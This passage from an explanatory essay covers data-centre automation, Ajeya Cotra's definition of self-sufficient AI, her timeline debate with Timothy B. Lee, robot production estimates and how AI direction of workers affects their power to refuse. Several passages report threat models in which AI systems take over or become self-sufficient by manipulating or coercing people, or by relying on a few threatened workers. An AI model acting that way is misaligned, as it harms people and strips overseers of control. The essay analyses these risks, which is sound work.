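| Server hall | Detect faults and move work elsewhere | Replace parts and cables |

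Most of the jobs in the right-hand column are repairs, and Meta is trying to automate some of them. It is testing robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB that plug in network cables and press power buttons, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. Reports repeat the claim that robots could take over 80% of technicians' work, but that figure is not a measurement. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* traces it to one worker's worry.

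According to a second-hand account, iPhone in Canada's *Meta is Looking to Replace Data Centre Workers with Robots* (2026), staff also fear a change that needs no robots. They expect Meta to bring in lower-paid "smart hands" who would follow an AI agent's instructions in real time.

### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots already in place. It would have to repair and eventually replace that equipment to avoid shutting down. Growing would also require it to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and construct new buildings and power stations. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will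 within ten.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run every power plant but humans still ran them, the AI systems might not survive without those workers. She expects the gap between what AI can do and what has been automated to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate and face little consumer regulation. This argument applies better to AI labs than to electricity companies, which regulators watch closely. She also warns that AI systems could take over while still relying on people for essential physical work, or could become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need.

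A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the path into stages according to how much output an industry would lose if all its human workers left. In every major industry today, the loss would be 100%. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point where the loss first drops below 100% and the machines can barely keep producing on their own. At "parity", removing the people would do less damage than removing the AI. At "supremacy", output would rise without the people.

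These stages also indicate how much a walkout could achieve. Because people and AI depend on each other's work, the output lost by removing the people and the output lost by removing the AI can add up to more than 100%. An industry could reach parity when removing the AI would cut output by 80% and removing the people would cut it by 70%. A strike there would still be disastrous for the owner, so workers could keep much of their bargaining power for some time after AI had begun to contribute more than they did. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and the production of chips and power to follow later.

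### Ten years or fifty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI decades later than Cotra does. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at under 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years earlier, he had watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still uncommon, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back. Once a humanoid robot can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones. He thinks present robots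 are far from that because their hands lack a human's touch and their parts wear out.

Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, as self-driving cars were. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. She also thinks robots may not be the only way to replace human workers, because very capable AI might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

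They also disagree about skills that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those skills, since chip production is holding back the AI industry, and that later systems will be better at learning by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the staff with AI would make a factory produce chips much faster. Cotra says the gain would come from building more factories, which is difficult now because trained people are scarce.

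Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing because the robots could do little useful work. They think that if robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, factories could be making 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision gears for the joints. Since a robot can work around the clock, 10 million of them could cover the shifts of about 30 million people.

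That comparison assumes the robots need no help. If each of the 10 million needed one hour of human repair a week, the repairs would take 250,000 full-time workers. Lee's objection about durability is therefore stronger than his objection about scale.

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they become, and Lee would also watch their cost and ease of repair. If general-purpose robots stopped improving for a couple of years, Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route. They differ over specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of chip factories and power plants as progress. Lee expects machines fixed to the factory floor to do 95–99% of a job while a person does the rest, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people remain essential.

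### When AI gives workers their instructions

Before robots can do everything, AI may direct the people who do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call this stage AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just carry a phone, and an AI would watch their work and advise them moment by moment. It could also redesign whole factories and coordinate large groups on complicated projects. They expect this stage to come first because it needs better software but not better robots.

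They estimate that it could multiply physical output by about ten. The estimate combines three factors:

- Average workers would approach the best, who produce 1.5–2 times as much as the mean within a firm. Davidson and Hadshar use 2.
- Average firms would approach the best-run ones, for a factor of 3.
- Office workers whose jobs had gone would move into physical work, which could double the number of people doing it.

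Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down. They call the paper a rough research note, and the multiplication is its weakest step. Some firms are more productive because they hire the best workers, so multiplying may count the same advantage twice. Twice as many people would also need more workspace and tools to produce twice as much. In a common economic model where labour earns 60% of income, output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power 0.6, so doubling the workforce alone would multiply output by only about 1.5. Leaving out the gain from better workers, the total would be 3 × 1.5, or 4.5.

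Even a smaller gain would tempt employers. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that workers might lose freedom as a result, and that directing their movements could make them more interchangeable. In the best case for workers, wages for physical work might rise.

Self-replicating factories would follow. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the worth of its buildings and machines, so reinvesting all of it could double them in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time from US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. Both calculations assume AI that can do any job a human can, so they estimate how fast industry might grow after the breakthrough that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

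### Many hands or few

People would have a different kind of power to refuse at a site where 1,000 workers follow instructions through earpieces than at one with 20 technicians and thousands of robots.

Any one of the 1,000 workers would be easy to replace, because the AI supplies the knowledge and a recruit could start within days. The camera that guides a worker would also record anyone who slowed down or talked about a strike, whereas the coal miners Mitchell describes worked out of their managers' sight. Workers given one step at a time may not know what the job is for, like people hired through online marketplaces. But the owner would struggle to replace all 1,000 at once, and workers who saw others refuse would be more likely to refuse too.

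Each worker matters much more if nobody else can do the repairs. Binder argues that growth could continue even if people still had to do one task in 20, because production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. After that growth, the same workforce could halt 20 times as much production, though Binder expects machines to have taken over the remaining tasks by then.

A staff of 20 is easier to choose, pay and threaten than a larger one. If one adult in a hundred would carry out any order, a city with 100,000 adults would contain about 1,000 such people. That is far more than the 20 the automated site needs, but barely enough to staff the other site. Cotra also worries that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few who are willing or under threat could be enough.

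People therefore have more opportunity to refuse in the future with many workers, as long as they can talk to one another and the state lets them stop work. A government that could order people to wear the cameras and forbid strikes would have less to fear from its workers. Binder also expects a robot boom to draw more people into factories at first, so workers' bargaining power could grow for a few years before shrinking.

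### Forecasts and records

The evidence that workers once had the power to refuse is stronger than the evidence that they will lose it. Officials and workers refused to serve Kapp, and historians can check the accounts against each other, although records favour refusals that succeeded. Nobody has yet seen self-sufficient AI. Cotra's median forecast for it is about ten years and Lee's is about fifty, though both considered much the same robots and chip factories. Cotra says that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the forecast time for people who expect it within a few years.

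Forecasters can earn trust by being right about shorter periods, but accurate forecasts of next year's AI models are weak evidence that someone can predict the repair costs of robots in 2036. Watching a machine work can also mislead people, as Lee's experience with the delivery robots shows.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count how many people it needs, and repeat the count over time. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and Lee agreed. But estimates of the expected staff at the Abilene data centre range from 57 to 1,700 depending on who did the counting, so anyone mapping the whole chain would first have to decide whom to include.
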